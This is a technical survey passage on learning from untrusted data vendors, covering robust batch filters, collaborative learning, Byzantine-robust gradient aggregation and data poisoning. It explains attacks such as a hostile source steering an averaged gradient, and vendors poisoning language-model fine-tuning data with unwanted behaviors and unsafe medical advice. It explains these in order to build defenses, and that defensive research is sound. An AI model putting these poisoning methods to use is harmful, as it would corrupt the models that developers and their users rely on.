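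When all honest sources share one distribution, Qiao's analysis gives an error of about (1 + d/N)/n, up to logarithms, where d is the VC dimension. For 20 vendors and d = 1, that is about 0.0001. When N is large compared with d, the error bound is roughly 1/ε times the lower bound. The method is fragile because one labeling mistake by an honest source can leave no rule that fits perfectly. It is also slow for large N, because the number of groups to check grows from 211 with 20 vendors to more than 10¹³⁹ with 1,000.

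### Extending the batch filter to classifiers

Jain and Orlitsky get their upper bound by adapting their filter for categories. A spam rule can make two kinds of mistakes, which are the events that it calls a legitimate message spam and that it calls a spam message legitimate. If the frequency of every such event in the filtered data is within γ of its true probability, every rule's error on the filtered data is within 2γ of its true error. The rule that does best on the filtered data then has an excess error of at most 4γ. This bound depends only on these events, so the filter can ignore all others.

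The algorithm scores and deletes batches as before, but the hypothesis class may now produce infinitely many events. Jain and Orlitsky replace them with a finite list, chosen so that every event differs from some listed event on at most a fraction ε/√n of the pooled records. More than half of the pooled records are honest, so the two events differ on at most twice that fraction of the honest records.

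For ε up to 0.4, the excess error from hostile sources is of order

ε√(log(1/ε)/n).

The corresponding term in Konstantinov and colleagues' bound is ε√(d/n), which is ten times larger for d = 100 than for d = 1. Jain and Orlitsky's bound doesn't grow with d, but the number of sources it requires does. It needs on the order of (d·log(n/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² batches. With d = 1, ε = 0.2 and n = 10,000, this is about 350, multiplied by a hidden constant, while the pairwise filter works with as few as three sources. Jain and Orlitsky's constants are also no better, and at this ε and n their proof gives an excess error of about 0.25.

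### Which classes a computer can handle

The general version of this filter has to go through every event on its list, which can be exponentially long. Jain and Orlitsky found a polynomial-time version for rules that use a single number and label everything inside a few intervals as spam, such as "spam if the number of links lies between a and b".

The method divides the number line into cells that each hold the same number of pooled records. An interval matches a union of whole cells except at its two ends. With enough cells the mismatch is negligible, and the cells can serve as categories in the 2019 filter. A 1994 algorithm by Wolfgang Maass then finds the best interval rule on the data that remain after filtering. The method needs many more sources, on the order of log(n/ε)·√n/ε³ per interval. For a single interval with ε = 0.2 and n = 10,000, the proof uses 1,000 cells, and the formula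 gives more than 100,000 sources.

The pairwise filter is fast whenever the developer can quickly find the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on arbitrarily labeled data, because computing the discrepancies and carrying out the final step both reduce to that search. This search is easy for link thresholds, where the developer can try every cutoff that occurs in the data.

Learning *halfspaces* can be computationally hard. These rules add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, as many traditional spam filters do. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), when no halfspace is perfect, even finding one that does slightly better than guessing is computationally intractable in general. This holds even for a single dataset with no hostile source, so dividing the data by source doesn't remove the difficulty.

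Fast algorithms for halfspaces depend on extra assumptions. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) handles a constant share of malicious records if the inputs follow a suitable distribution and a wide margin separates the two classes. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) covers inputs made up of yes/no features. Its proof assumes the corrupted share is the 25th power of the target error, divided by a large constant. For an error of 0.1, that is less than one record in 10²⁵. Both algorithms work on a single dataset and do not use batches.

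With neural networks, a developer can only approximate the pairwise filter, using ordinary training. If training on the label-flipped mixture finds a network that does well, the two batches differ by at least the gap this network shows. If it finds none, the batches may still differ in a way that training missed, and the filter could accept a source it should have rejected.

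## Telling a hostile supplier from an honest but unusual one

Developers often buy from a vendor because its data differ from everyone else's. A company whose spam filter performs poorly on Portuguese will look for a vendor of Portuguese messages, and that vendor's batch won't resemble any other. The batch filters described so far would treat the difference as a sign of tampering.

This can happen even when every label is correct. Suppose 20% of most vendors' messages are spam, but one honest vendor collects mail sent to old, widely leaked addresses, and 60% of its messages are spam. The rule "nothing is spam" misclassifies 20% of the messages from most vendors and 60% of this vendor's, so the discrepancy between this vendor and the others is at least 0.4. With 20 vendors and 10,000 records each, the pairwise filter's cutoff is about 0.115, so it rejects this vendor. A developer could widen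 the definition of honesty to include this vendor, but the honest deviation η would have to be at least 0.4, and error bounds that grow with η would then guarantee almost nothing.

### When every source is honest

*Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) allows the sources' inputs to differ in any way, as long as one rule labels all of them correctly. One example is a group of hospitals that have different patients but want to predict the same disease. The goal is an error of at most τ at every hospital, which is stricter than a small average error.

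The *overhead* is the total number of records needed divided by the number needed for a single source. If N hospitals each collect enough data to learn alone, the overhead is N. Blum and colleagues reduce it to order ln N when each hospital may have its own classifier and N is at most proportional to the VC dimension d.

1. The learner draws records equally from all sources and finds a rule with an average error of at most τ/4.
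2. At least half of the sources must then have an error of at most τ/2, since otherwise the average would be higher.
3. The learner tests the rule on a few fresh records from each source. Sources that pass keep the rule and leave.
4. The learner repeats the process with the remaining sources, which takes about log₂ N rounds.

If all sources must share one classifier, the learner keeps drawing data from sources that already have a good rule. With 1,000 sources, it trains 130 rules, chosen so that at least 78 of them have an error of at most τ/6 at any given source. The final classifier takes a majority vote, which is wrong on an input only if at least 65 rules are wrong. At most 52 of those can be rules that are bad for the source, so at least 13 of its 78 good rules must also be wrong. Since 13 is a sixth of 78, the vote's error is at most six times the τ/6 bound on the good rules, which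 is τ.

This version has an overhead of order ln² N. *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) reduced it to order ln N and showed that no method can do better when N is at most polynomial in d. For 1,000 sources, ignoring constants, the overhead falls from 48 to 7. So when the sources are honest, a shared classifier needs hardly more data than separate ones.

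### One contradiction that nobody can settle

Qiao proved that if a single source is hostile, no learner can guarantee one classifier that serves every honest source, even with unlimited data.

Suppose 18 of 20 vendors send only invoices, all labeled "not spam". The other two send only copies of the same investment offer, which vendor A labels "spam" and vendor B labels "not spam". One of the two is hostile, and the data look the same whichever one it is. The other 18 vendors can't settle the disagreement because they have never seen the offer, so the learner can do no better than guess at random which label is right. A shared classifier has to give the offer one label, and if it picks the wrong one, it misclassifies everything sent by the honest vendor of the two.

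This problem is easy to miss in the average error. Failing one of the 19 honest vendors completely adds only about 5% to the average error across them, and with 1,000 vendors it would add 0.1%. Qiao's motivating example is a speech recognizer that works for 99.9% of users and fails for the rest, perhaps because of their accent.

Qiao avoids this problem by giving every source its own classifier. Vendor A gets one that calls the offer spam and vendor B gets one that doesn't, so whichever vendor is honest gets a classifier that agrees with its labels. This suits speech recognition, where a saboteur would ruin only their own recognizer, but it doesn't help a developer who has to release a single spam filter.

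### What separate classifiers cost

Qiao's algorithm works like the one for all-honest sources, except that it chooses each rule by searching for a consistent group of sources, as described in the previous section. It tests the rule on every remaining source, assigns it to those where it works, and removes them. Each round removes at least half of the remaining sources. Once hostile sources could make up more than a tenth of those left, the algorithm stops sharing data between sources and trains a separate classifier for each one.

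The overhead is of order

εN + ln N

when N is at most proportional to d. For 1,000 sources of which ten are hostile, this is about 17, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 for learning separately. The algorithm shares data for at most four rounds and then trains fewer than 100 classifiers individually. With 20 vendors of which four are hostile, it never shares data at all, because the hostile share is above a tenth from the start.

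The εN term is unavoidable. In Qiao's lower bound, 989 of the 1,000 sources send only a blank message, whose label everyone knows. One honest source has informative data, and the ten hostile sources imitate it, each with a different made-up rule. The learner can't tell which of the 11 is honest, so it has to collect enough data to learn from each of them. An honest but unusual source takes more data to serve because saboteurs can pretend to be unusual too.

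Qiao conjectured that this search is unavoidably slow if the number of hostile sources grows as some power of N. In that case, any algorithm that fits rules only a polynomial number of times would have an overhead at least nearly linear in N. If only a fixed number of sources are hostile, the learner can try every possible set of hostile sources in polynomial time.

The evidence comes from a graph with one dot for each source, where two dots are joined if their sources' labels don't conflict. Sources can be set up so that a single rule fits a group exactly when all its dots are joined to one another, forming a *clique*. David Zuckerman proved that finding a fairly small clique is NP-hard, even when the graph is known to contain one with a constant share of the dots. A fast algorithm that looks for consistent groups might therefore satisfy only N^(1−β) of the N sources per round, for any β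 below 1, and would need about N^β rounds. This argument covers only algorithms built like Qiao's, so a different approach might avoid the problem.

### Vendors that each cover one part

A specialized vendor may have only some kinds of records. *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (Kleinberg, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies when a learner can combine data from such vendors into one distribution. Each provider covers a known subset of the k categories and returns draws from the target distribution restricted to that subset.

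In the earlier mix of 50% complaints, 30% questions and 20% praise, one provider might cover only complaints and questions, and another only questions and praise. The first would return complaints and questions in the ratio 5:3, and the second would return questions and praise in the ratio 3:2. Because both cover questions, the learner can combine the ratios into 5:3:2 and recover the whole mix. If the second provider covered only praise, all its records would be praise, whether praise made up 2% or 90% of all messages.

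Kleinberg and colleagues describe this with a graph that joins two categories if some provider covers both. Given a list of the categories that occur, the learner can eventually recover the distribution whenever the graph is connected, meaning that a chain of joined categories links any two. But the number of records it needs may depend on the distribution. If questions are extremely rare, hardly any records connect complaints to praise, and the learner may need a very large number of records to estimate the ratios. A fixed number of records is enough for every possible distribution only if each pair of categories appears together at some provider.

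The number of records a learner needs depends on how the providers overlap. To get within total variation distance τ of the target distribution over k categories, it needs about k/τ² records if one provider covers everything, but may need as many as k²/τ² otherwise. For 1,000 categories and τ = 0.1, these are 100,000 and 100 million records, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The amount of data needed is large when every provider covers the same very common category and only a few others. Suppose half of all messages are greetings and the rest are spread evenly over 999 categories. A provider that covers greetings and two other categories returns one of the other two only about once in 500 records. Providers with narrower coverage can be much more useful. If there is one for every pair of categories, the amount of data needed falls back to about k/τ², up to logarithmic factors.

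None of these providers is hostile, because the model assumes that each returns true draws from its part of the distribution. Without that assumption, the chain of ratios is easy to attack. If the provider of questions and praise reports them in the ratio 3:20 instead of 3:2, the learner estimates that praise makes up 71% of all messages. No other provider covers praise, so the learner has no data that would reveal the error. To protect against this, the developer needs overlap between providers that would look wasteful if all of them were honest. As with the investment offer, it takes at least three sources for the same comparison to outvote one liar.

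### Skills that only one vendor teaches

The same trade-off appears when developers fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further on specialized data. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model on each vendor's data, combines the models' predictions to write new training answers, and then trains a fresh model on those answers. In the strictest version, each possible next token (a word or part of a word) gets the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, so one vendor can't introduce a behavior alone.

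They tested this with four datasets, each of which taught its own unwanted opening word. Three also taught the model to end its answers with a joke. The strict rule removed the unwanted openings, but it also removed the joke, which appeared in none of 128 answers. When support from three models was enough, the joke appeared in 104 of 128 answers and the openings were still absent.

A vendor can also differ from the others only in its wording. When one dataset introduced the joke with "Joke:" and another with "Humor:", the strict rule kept the joke in 5 of 128 answers. Comparing short continuations by meaning before combining the predictions raised the count to 111.

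Lowering the required support lets in harm too. An experiment with unsafe medical advice again required support from three of four models. Out of 80 answers, 1 was bad when one model had learned from harmful data, 13 when two had, and 36 when three had. The method assumes that more vendors teach the useful behavior than any one harmful behavior. A skill that only one vendor teaches doesn't meet this condition, and keeping it would mean accepting whatever any single vendor teaches.

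### A few records to settle the dispute

Trusted reference data can help when comparing vendors can't. In the *semi-verified learning* setting of *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016), the learner has a large dataset, of which only a share h is honest, and a few verified records known to come from the target distribution.

The large dataset narrows the possible answers, and the developer can use verified records to choose among them. About log m verified records are typically enough to pick from a list of m candidates produced by list-decodable learning. In the earlier example of honest raters and saboteurs, one rating from someone the developer trusts is enough to choose between the two opposite rules that remained. Charikar and colleagues prove that one verified record can also be enough in some problems with many unknown parameters, because the untrusted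 data already confine the answer to a small region.

However, the chosen candidate can't be more accurate than the best one on the list. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier methods produced only rough candidates, so learners that relied on them had large errors even with verified data.

Verified records also have to cover the disputed cases. If the investment offer makes up 1% of all traffic, a random set of 100 verified messages contains no copy of it about 37% of the time. A developer who knows which message is in dispute can avoid this risk by having one copy labeled in-house.

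### Weighting sources by their distance from clean data

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, use a reference set to decide how much each source should count. Let D_i be the discrepancy between source i and the reference set, n_i the number of records from that source, and w_i its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The method chooses the weights that minimize

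Σ w_i·D_i + λ·√(Σ w_i²/n_i).

The left-hand sum is small when most of the weight goes to sources that resemble the reference set. The square root is small when the weight is spread over many records, which reduces sampling error. The learner chooses λ by cross-validation, trying several values and checking each on reference records held back from training.

Suppose λ = 1, the reference set has 100 records, and each of 20 vendors has 10,000 records and a discrepancy of 0.05. The quantity being minimized is √(1/100) = 0.1 with all the weight on the reference set, and 0.05 + 0.002 = 0.052 with the weight spread evenly over the vendors. The vendors' data are therefore worth using even though they differ slightly from the target. If each vendor's discrepancy were 0.2, the method would put most of the weight on the reference set instead.

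The method sets no limit on the share of bad sources because it compares sources with the reference set rather than with a majority. But the error bound it relies on assumes that every source draws independently from some fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover an adversary who reads the other batches before composing its own.

In one experiment, a learner had to tell positive reviews from negative ones for 957 Amazon products. For each product, it had 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the other products.

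| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Weighting by discrepancy | 28.9% |
| Trusted reviews only | 30.1% |
| All reviews pooled | 31.2% |
| Median of the separate models' predictions | 32.5% |

Nobody tampered with these reviews, but they cover different products, and a review of a USB drive isn't much help in judging reviews of a novel. Pooling the honest but unusual sources worked worse than ignoring them, and taking a median, a standard defense against outliers, worked even worse. Weighting the sources gained 1.2 percentage points over using the trusted reviews alone.

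Konstantinov and Lampert also tested deliberate corruption on 37,322 animal photographs, where the task was to predict 85 attributes, such as whether an animal is black. They split most of the photographs into 60 groups of 500, kept one group as the reference set, and damaged some or all of the other 59. In some tests they shuffled the labels or marked every photograph as having the attribute, and in others they blurred the images or swapped their colors. They tested six kinds of damage on each attribute, for a total of 510 combinations. With 50 of the 59 groups damaged, weighting beat training on the reference set alone by a clear margin in 442 combinations and tied in the other 68. With all 59 damaged, it tied in all 510.

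A small reference set can protect a learner against crude damage even when most sources are bad. An adversary who knew the method could try to supply data that matches the reference set closely enough to earn a high weight. With only 100 reference records, a rule's measured error rate can easily be off by 5 percentage points by chance, so the comparison misses small manipulations.

### Fairness when sources differ

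Without reference data, the developer has to compare sources with one another. The FLEA filter of Iofinova and colleagues does this to protect both accuracy and fairness.

They tested it on US census data, split by state into 51 sources of up to 10,000 people each. The protected attribute was gender. They manipulated between 5 and 25 of the sources in ten ways, such as flipping labels or recorded genders, and ran a control without changes. The table gives each method's worst results over these tests. The oracle is given the list of clean sources. The gap is the difference in approval rates between men and women, in percentage points.

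| Sources manipulated | Pooling: accuracy, gap | FLEA: accuracy, gap | Oracle: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 51 | 74.4%, 6.6 | 75.4%, 0.6 | 75.2%, 0.5 |
| 20 of 51 | 71.2%, 26.6 | 75.3%, 0.6 | 75.3%, 0.3 |
| 25 of 51 | 58.2%, 26.1 | 74.0%, 5.8 | 75.1%, 0.4 |

With 20 bad sources, pooling lowers accuracy by only about 4 percentage points but opens a gap of 26.6 points between men and women. A developer who monitored only accuracy might well miss the attack. FLEA removes almost all of the damage until nearly half of the sources are bad.

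These sources differ from one another, but the theorem allows only very small differences. Iofinova and colleagues prove that with enough data FLEA's accuracy and fairness estimates are off by a term of order η plus sampling error, where η is how far honest sources may deviate. The proof requires 18η to be less than the smaller group's share of the population. If that share is 20%, η must be below about 0.011. The guarantee covers only *demographic parity*, which requires equal approval rates, and not measures such as equal error rates.

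### Do these filters remove minority data?

FLEA keeps 26 of the 51 sources no matter how many are manipulated, so when only five are, it discards at least 20 honest states. Accuracy doesn't suffer, presumably because the states are similar enough to replace one another in this task. The experiment also measures fairness between men and women, but both groups live in every state. It doesn't test what happens to a minority whose data come mostly from one unusual source, which would be among the first sources FLEA discards.

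*On the Conflict of Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) makes a general version of this objection for systems in which participants exchange model updates instead of data. It argues that an update's distance from the others is a poor sign of malice. Participants could judge an update by how it changes the model's behavior, but this works only if they already know a lot about the task, in which case they have little left to learn from others.

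The Amazon experiment partly answers the objection, since one hundred trusted reviews were enough for the learner to benefit from other products' data, although the gain was small. The animal experiment is stronger evidence because the learner usually benefited from the clean groups even when 50 of the 59 groups were damaged. But neither experiment included a strategic adversary, which is the case the objection is about.

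Another approach is to look for contradictions instead of differences. Qiao's search for a consistent group can keep an honest vendor that sends only Portuguese messages, as long as one rule fits both its labels and the rest of the group's. The method relies on perfectly consistent labels, which real vendors rarely supply. It also lets in a hostile vendor that lies only about messages nobody else has.

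The objection therefore holds for filters that use only the batches. They must either reject the unusual vendor or trust it on any data that no other vendor covers. A developer who wants the Portuguese messages needs outside evidence about them, either from other vendors of Portuguese messages or from its own checks. Checks work well against widespread tampering. If the vendor has mislabeled 5% of its messages, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one bad label. If it has mislabeled only one message in 1,000, the chance is 9.5%.

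## Byzantine training, in which sources send updates instead of data

The methods so far all need the records themselves. In *federated learning*, each source, such as a hospital or a phone, keeps its records and sends a central server only the results of computing on them. Some of these sources may be hostile too, and part of the research on that problem also applies to a developer who buys data.

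### One round of training

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe training as a series of rounds.

1. The server sends the current model to all N sources.
2. Each honest source computes the gradient of the model's error on its own records, with one number per model parameter.
3. The sources send their gradients to the server.
4. The server combines the N gradients into one and moves the model a small step in the opposite direction, to lower the error.

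A hostile source can send anything in step 3, and can change what it sends every round. Hostile sources can also collude, and they know every honest gradient and the server's rule for combining them. Such failures are called *Byzantine*, after the Byzantine generals problem that Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed in 1982.

Servers usually combine gradients by averaging, which lets a single hostile source dictate the result. With five sources, the hostile one can make the average equal any vector U by sending 5U minus the sum of the other four gradients. Blanchard and colleagues proved that any fixed weighted sum has the same weakness, as long as every source has a nonzero weight.

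### A median for each parameter

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) replaces the average with the *coordinate-wise median*, which takes the median of the sources' numbers for each parameter separately. Suppose a spam filter has two parameters, a weight for links and a weight for message length, and source E is hostile.

| Source | Links | Length |
|---|---|---|
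| A | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| C | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| D | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| E (hostile) | −20 | 30 |
| Average of A to D | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| Average of all five | −3.12 | 5.68 |
| Median of all five | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The numbers for links, in order, are −20, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, so the median is 1.0. For length they are −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, −0.1 and 30, so the median is −0.4. If the current weights are 2 and 1 and the step size is 0.1, the server changes them to 1.9 and 1.04. The plain average would have moved both weights in the wrong direction.

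E could still raise the median from 1.0 to 1.1 by sending a huge positive number for links instead, but it can't push the median outside the range of the honest values.

Yin and colleagues also study the *trimmed mean*, which drops a set share of the largest and smallest numbers and averages the rest. Dropping the largest and smallest number gives 1.0 for links and −0.33 for length. Blanchard and colleagues propose Krum, which instead picks one whole gradient, the one closest to its nearest neighbors. Here that is B's. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, an extension that uses several gradients. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof of MultiKrum's robustness.

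### The error rate and its conditions

With n records per source, the median method ends up within a distance of order

ε/√n + 1/√(Nn) + 1/n

of the best parameters, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the number of parameters. (Counting only the honest records would turn the second term into 1/√((1 − ε)Nn), which is larger by a factor of at most √2.) The first two terms are the familiar ones from untrusted batches, and Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid them. The third appears because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. It matters when there are many small sources. For 20 vendors with 10,000 records each, a fifth of them hostile, it is only 0.0001, about a twentieth of either of the other terms. For a million phones with 100 records each and ε = 0.01, the three terms are 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.01.

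The theorem assumes that all honest records come from one distribution and that the gradients have bounded variance and skewness. The loss must also be smooth, meaning its gradient changes gradually, and its average over the distribution must be strongly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point. For smooth losses whose average is not strongly convex, including those of many neural networks, the same rate bounds only the steepness of the loss at the best point training reaches.

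The theorem also requires many sources. At ε = 0.2 and n = 10,000, its condition requires about 200 sources for a model with one parameter and about 27,000 for one with 100 parameters, if the constants that describe the loss are around 1. A company with 20 vendors has far too few. The error bound for the trimmed mean has no such requirement and no 1/n term, but it grows in proportion to the number of parameters. It also requires gradients with lighter tails and an upper limit on ε.

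Both rules can be inaccurate for large models. If the gradients are only known to have bounded covariance, the error can be √d times the best possible for a model with d parameters, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). For a million parameters, that factor is 1,000.

Yin and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which they split at random among 40 machines. They relabeled each digit y as 9 − y on two of the machines. A simple classifier reached 76.8% accuracy with averaging, 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean, compared with 88.0% when no labels were changed. The two machines computed their gradients correctly from false labels, so a data vendor could have done the same damage.

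### When honest sources disagree

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) show in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that the median can fail when nobody is attacking. In an example like theirs, 11 honest sources send +1 and 10 send −1, so the average is about 0.05 but the median is 1. They also trained a network on a version of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others and each of 20 sources held only some of the digits. Averaging reached 98.75% accuracy and the median reached 80.36%, because the network trained with the median learned only the two or three most common digits.

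Their remedy, *bucketing*, puts the gradients into small random groups and averages each group before applying the robust rule. With groups of two, the median's accuracy rose to 95.59%. But one hostile source spoils its whole group's average, so the hostile share of what the rule receives can double.

Bucketing can't remove the error completely. Suppose 16 of 20 vendors send a gradient of 0 and four send 1, and the server knows that four vendors are hostile but not which ones. If the hostile vendors are the four that sent 1, the honest average is 0. If the hostile vendors are among those that sent 0, the four that sent 1 are honest specialists and the honest average is 4/16 = 0.25. A rule that gives the right answer whenever all honest vendors agree has to return 0, so it is off by 0.25 in the second case, however many records each vendor holds.

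Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version. Let ζ² be the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean. For some problems, every algorithm, however long it trains, ends at a point where the squared length of the true gradient, which would be zero at the optimum, is at least of order εζ². *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves a similar lower bound that depends on the quality of the server's combining rule.

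A large enough model may avoid this floor. If one setting of the parameters fits every honest source's data, all the honest gradients are zero there. The honest updates therefore become more alike as training approaches that setting, and an attacker's updates stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues consider such a fit realistic for modern networks, but it is impossible if honest sources contradict each other, for example by giving the same message different labels.

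### From hostile gradients to poisoned records

A data buyer computes all the gradients itself, so a hostile vendor can influence them only through its records. If the buyer computes one gradient per vendor and combines them with a robust rule, any guarantee against arbitrary gradients also covers poisoned records. The limits on what a defense can achieve against arbitrary gradients might not apply to poisoned records, because a vendor could do much less damage with records.

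For one family of systems they are equally strong. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, study personalized federated learning, in which each user has a local model and a penalty ties all the local models to a shared one. They prove that a user can steer the shared model to a chosen target by sending false gradients if and only if some false dataset brings it as close to that target as the user likes. The theorem has several conditions:

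- The losses are convex, and the penalty is one of a few standard types.
- The server uses a constant step size, and the false gradients settle down to a limit.
- Any user who supplies enough honest data eventually gets the local model that fits them.
- The attacker can supply as many records as it wants.

A buyer can limit the last point by fixing the size of each delivery. The third condition generally fails for deep networks, but the theory applies when developers retrain only the last layer. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) reports that gradient attacks can also be turned into effective poisoning in non-convex settings, which the theorem doesn't cover.

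Because of the equivalence, known limits on Byzantine training also apply to learning from poisoned data. An honest majority is again necessary. With F hostile users out of N, no method can guarantee an error below F/(N − F) times the largest distance between honest users' preferred models. For four hostile vendors out of 20, that factor is 0.25, as in the example above.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) object in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that the 2022 equivalence covers only systems that average gradients. The evidence for robust rules is mixed. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* that hostile sources restricted to poisoning their own data can still force an excess loss of order εζ²/μ, where μ describes how sharply the loss curves. A trimmed-mean method achieves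 the same order against arbitrary gradients, so defending against the stronger attacker does not increase the order of the worst-case excess loss. But this analysis assumes that honest sources draw fresh records at every step, whereas a purchased dataset is fixed.

Boudou and colleagues analyze fixed datasets and do find a difference between poisoned data and false gradients. They measure *stability*, which is how much the trained model's loss on any example can change when one honest record changes. An unstable method may do well on its training data and badly on new data. For convex losses and one robust rule, poisoned data from F hostile sources out of N add instability of order F/(N − F). When at least a third of the sources are hostile, false gradients can add instability of order √(F/(N − 2F)). With seven hostile sources out of 15, these expressions equal about 0.9 and 2.6. When less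 than a third are hostile, simulations still show a gap, but its order is an open question.

A data buyer faces a more limited attacker than a federated server does. A poisoner must commit to a dataset before training starts, and its gradients must be true gradients of the loss, whereas a Byzantine source can watch the other sources and change its behavior during training.

Robust rules can be the wrong choice. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers hostile sources that can change only labels. False labels can shift a gradient only by a limited amount, while a robust rule may discard honest sources that look unusual. If the honest sources differ enough, plain averaging has the best possible order of error and beats the robust rules. The median won against false labels in the experiment of Yin and colleagues,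 but all the honest machines in that experiment had similar data. A buyer should therefore measure how much its vendors differ before choosing a rule.

### Training without a server

Companies or hospitals that don't want to trust a central server can exchange models directly, but if everyone contacts everyone, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of participants. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, October 2025) proposes Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning. In each round, every participant trains its own model, requests the models of a few randomly chosen others, and combines them with its own using a robust rule. Participants receive only the models they request, so attackers can't flood everyone with bad ones.

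An honest participant may by chance pick mostly hostile partners, so the sample must be large enough to make this unlikely throughout training. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of participants. In a simulation of the sampling alone, 30 partners per participant were enough for 100,000 participants, a tenth of them hostile. Sampling saves less in small groups. With 100 participants, 10 of them hostile, and 15 partners each, a participant had to be prepared for seven hostile models among 16.

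The method reached high accuracy on MNIST in that setting and with six hostile participants out of 30. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached close to 75% with three hostile participants out of 20. Contacting six partners per round worked as well as contacting all 19. The attackers saw the honest models before answering and could send different false models to different participants. The method doesn't remove the floor caused by differences between honest sources.

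### Hostile majorities and fifty clean records

A server that holds a few clean records can tolerate a hostile majority of sources, as in semi-verified learning. The simplest defense is to train on the clean records alone, but 50 records are too few to estimate thousands of parameters accurately. In *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the clean records only where the sources' gradients are least reliable.

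1. The server looks for directions in which the gradients vary suspiciously much.
2. It deletes gradients at random, favoring those that lie far out in these directions, until only a few such directions remain.
3. In those few directions, it uses the gradient from the clean records.
4. In all other directions, it uses the average of the gradients that are left.

If a share h of the sources is honest and the server has C clean records, the error is of order (σ/√h)·(1/√C + 1/√n), where σ² bounds the variance of a single record's gradient in any direction. This holds when the hostile sources are a random subset. The error doesn't depend on the number of parameters d as long as there are at least about d/h sources. Ignoring constants, with h = 0.2, C = 50, n = 100 and d = 100, the error is 0.54σ from 500 sources, compared with 1.4σ from the clean records alone. No method can reduce this error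 by more than a constant factor.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with 500 sources and 50 clean records. With 400 of the sources hostile, it matched earlier methods on a regression with 20 parameters and clearly beat them on one with 100. It also did better on MNIST. The attacks were crude, consisting of random noise or gradients with the sign reversed. The experiments took only five directions from the clean records, while the proof requires more than 40 when this share of sources is honest. The theory also assumes that all honest sources share one distribution and that the attacker doesn't know the clean records.

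### What a data buyer has and what it lacks

A data buyer has the records, so it can read them, search them for duplicates, relabel a sample, or retrain without one vendor and compare the results. A federated server receives only gradients and must handle them every round, while a buyer can hold a delivery for weeks. A contract can also require the vendor to disclose where its data came from, or let the buyer withhold payment. The buyer computes the gradients itself, so it knows they match the data. Boudou and colleagues suggest that federated systems use zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a source show that its update matches the dataset it committed to without revealing the data. Such proofs don't detect poisoned records, so they would give the server only an assurance the buyer already has.

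What the buyer lacks is numbers. Its dozen or so vendors are too few for the median theorem or for the method of Liu and colleagues. (Numbers can mislead a server too, since an attacker can often create fake accounts cheaply, as Farhadkhani and colleagues point out.)

Robust rules are also hard to use in ordinary training, which mixes records from all vendors at every step. To use the median, a buyer has to compute a separate gradient for each vendor. If a step uses 1,000 records split evenly among 20 vendors, each gradient is computed from only 50 records, and a hostile vendor can hide in the extra noise. Averaging each vendor's gradients over recent steps, as Karimireddy and colleagues do, reduces this noise but not the real differences between vendors.

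## Suppliers that are only partly compromised

Most of the guarantees so far rely on Assumption 4, that honest batches contain no hostile records. Recent work still makes this assumption. Kamath and colleagues let an adversary rewrite a share ε of the batches, but the rest stay as the honest sources drew them. *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (Tian, Li and Avella Medina, 2026) allows honest sources to differ from one another, but the adversary can't change their data either.

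A real vendor may supply both good and bad data. Its crawler may pick up a few poisoned pages, or one employee may alter a few hundred records out of 10,000. Even a malicious supplier has a reason to send mostly good data. In *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, Hayes and Ohrimenko (2018) consider up to 20 organizations, such as banks, that pool their records. Each organization receives the joint model only if that model beats one trained on the organization's own data, so an attacker has to contribute something useful.

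In the experiments, ten parties supplied equal amounts of data, and the attacker altered up to as many records as one party supplied. When it altered 5% of all records, equal to half of one batch, the model assigned 37% of newsgroup posts containing the word "Computer" to the topic of baseball, up from zero. In a credit card dataset, the share of single men who the model predicted would default rose from 11% to 23%. The joint model was still more accurate overall than a model trained on one party's data alone.

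Hayes and Ohrimenko's defense trains the model to ignore patterns specific to one party's data, so it should miss a false pattern that appears equally in every batch.

### Calling the vendor hostile or honest

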